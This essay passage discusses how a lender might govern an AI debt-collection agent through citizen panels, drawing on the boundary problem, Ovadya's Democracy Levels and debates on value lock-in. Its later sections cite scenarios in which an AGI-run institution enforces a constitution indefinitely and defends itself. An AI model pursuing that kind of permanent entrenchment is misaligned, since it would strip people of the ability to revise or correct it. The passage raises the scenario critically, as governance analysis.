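The lender chose the original rules, and debtors had no say in them. A public vote on who should sit on the panel would only raise the question of who may vote. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) called this the problem of constituting the demos, the group entitled to decide. This problem, also known as the boundary problem, arises because a group cannot democratically decide its own membership before it exists.

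Goodin argued that the group making a decision should include everyone whose interests the decision might affect. The group can't be limited to the people actually affected, because who they are depends on what the group decides. Clearing a harsh message affects the debtors who receive it, while condemning it may affect other borrowers, who pay more interest when the lender recovers less. For a national lender, Goodin's principle would include nearly every adult, and arguably children too.

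In *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) argue that the regress is harmless because a decision doesn't have to be democratic "all the way down". Suppose a monarch who is about to resign lays down fair voting rules and hands power to the people, who then deliberate as equals and reach a unanimous decision. They argue that this decision is democratic even if the people would have rejected the monarch's rules in an earlier vote.

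This seems right, and it means that a lender's choice of rules does not by itself discredit the panel, but it doesn't show which rules are good. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson add that this depends on why one wants democracy. If the purpose is to protect people's interests, the panel should represent everyone the agent might harm. If the purpose is to ensure that nobody lives under another's power without a say, people who already owe this lender money have the best claim to a seat.

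The monarch in the example also gives up the throne, but a lender that can dissolve its panel after a verdict it dislikes has not given up comparable power.

### Who can ignore the panel

Ovadya and colleagues offer a way to describe how much power an organisation has given up. Their Democracy Levels framework, which borrows its form from the levels of automation in self-driving cars, has six levels. For the debt agent they would be:

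- L0: the lender decides alone which messages are harmful.
- L1: the lender asks a panel for advice when it likes, and interprets the advice as it likes.
- L2: the panel's decisions take effect unless the lender vetoes them by a process fixed in advance.
- L3: the panel's decisions are binding.
- L4: binding panels also meet automatically, for example whenever the agent starts to send a new kind of message.
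- L5: a system of checks and balances, no longer controlled by the lender, also decides when and how panels meet.

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation of its social networks, is at L4 for individual posts, because it regularly makes binding rulings on them, but at L1 for general policy, where it only gives advice. The levels do not measure whether an organisation represents the public, which the Board was not designed to do.

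The yearly debt panel could have the same split, at L4 for messages and L0 for its own rules, because the lender alone decides who sits on it and what it is asked. Most of the procedural lock-in is in the rules. A panel that amends its own rules is closer to L5, but a single body that both judges messages and controls who succeeds it lacks the checks and balances that L5 requires. The lender could add some by having one panel judge messages and a separately drawn panel revise the rules.

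Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether an organisation is technically and legally able to bind itself. A proof can help with the technical part by showing that the agent sends nothing without the panel's approval. But the proof covers only the agent, so the lender can still switch it off and hire a call centre, or install another agent with a more convenient specification. To prevent this, a regulator would have to make the panel's approval a condition of the lender's licence.

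Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving to a higher, more binding level too soon can commit an organisation to bad decisions, for example if participants are poorly informed or easy to manipulate. They add that a process can be binding for a limited time, such as two years. This would suit an untested debt panel, because the lender couldn't ignore an unwelcome verdict during that time, but everyone could reconsider the arrangement before it became permanent.

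### Locking in the ability to change

A panel that can change any rule can also prevent further changes. The philosopher William MacAskill described the general problem in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as the lock-in paradox, because people may have to lock some things in to keep other options open. A hostile review by the free-market think tank AIER took his rejection of an "entirely laissez-faire approach" as a sign that he has little faith in undirected activity. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), another critical essay, quotes his advice to push for open-minded, exploratory values if lock-in is coming anyway.

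For the debt panel, the only locked-in rule could be that no amendment may make later amendments harder. A program could check this by comparing numbers of votes and lengths of terms, without judging harm. The rule would stop a captured panel from abolishing the yearly draw. It would also stop an honest panel from raising the number of votes an amendment needs, so the lender would have to include such safeguards from the start.

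This resembles a distinction Suber discusses between two kinds of unlimited power. Continuing power can do anything except permanently limit itself, while self-embracing power can also limit itself permanently. Suber doubts that lawmakers have to choose between them on paper, because later generations will repeal an "irrevocable" limit if they want to.

That confidence depends on people applying the rules. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill describes an institution that gives an artificial general intelligence (AGI) the goal of enforcing its constitution and the power to do so. Such an institution would not need later generations to accept its rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that constitutions and scriptures last for centuries partly because people can copy them unchanged, and argues that AI could make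 it possible to store and copy an entire regime. An AI system that kept a model of the 2026 panel and enforced its verdicts for ever would be a small example.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that an AI-run institution could pursue its agenda for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that this assumes something close to world peace. That is a fair objection to the timescale, but a much weaker institution could still outlast everybody who had a say in its rules. A debt specification that many lenders shared and AI systems enforced might last for decades without any agreement between great powers. A single lender's panel is less worrying, because a regulator can still withdraw the lender's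 licence.

Schliesser also thinks MacAskill pays too little attention to institutions that keep people's values diverse. MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period when many philosophies competed. Schliesser replies that historians also call it the Warring States period, and that the absence of an empire helps many values survive, though he doesn't think pluralism requires war.

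Lenders with separate panels could provide some of this diversity. If nine panels condemned late-night offers and the tenth cleared them, a regulator would have reason to check how the tenth chose its members or wrote its case files. A regulator could not make that comparison with a single national panel. But the lenders would lose the savings from sharing one specification, and debtors would get different protection depending on who held their debt. Many debtors would not have chosen who that was, since lenders often sell debts on.
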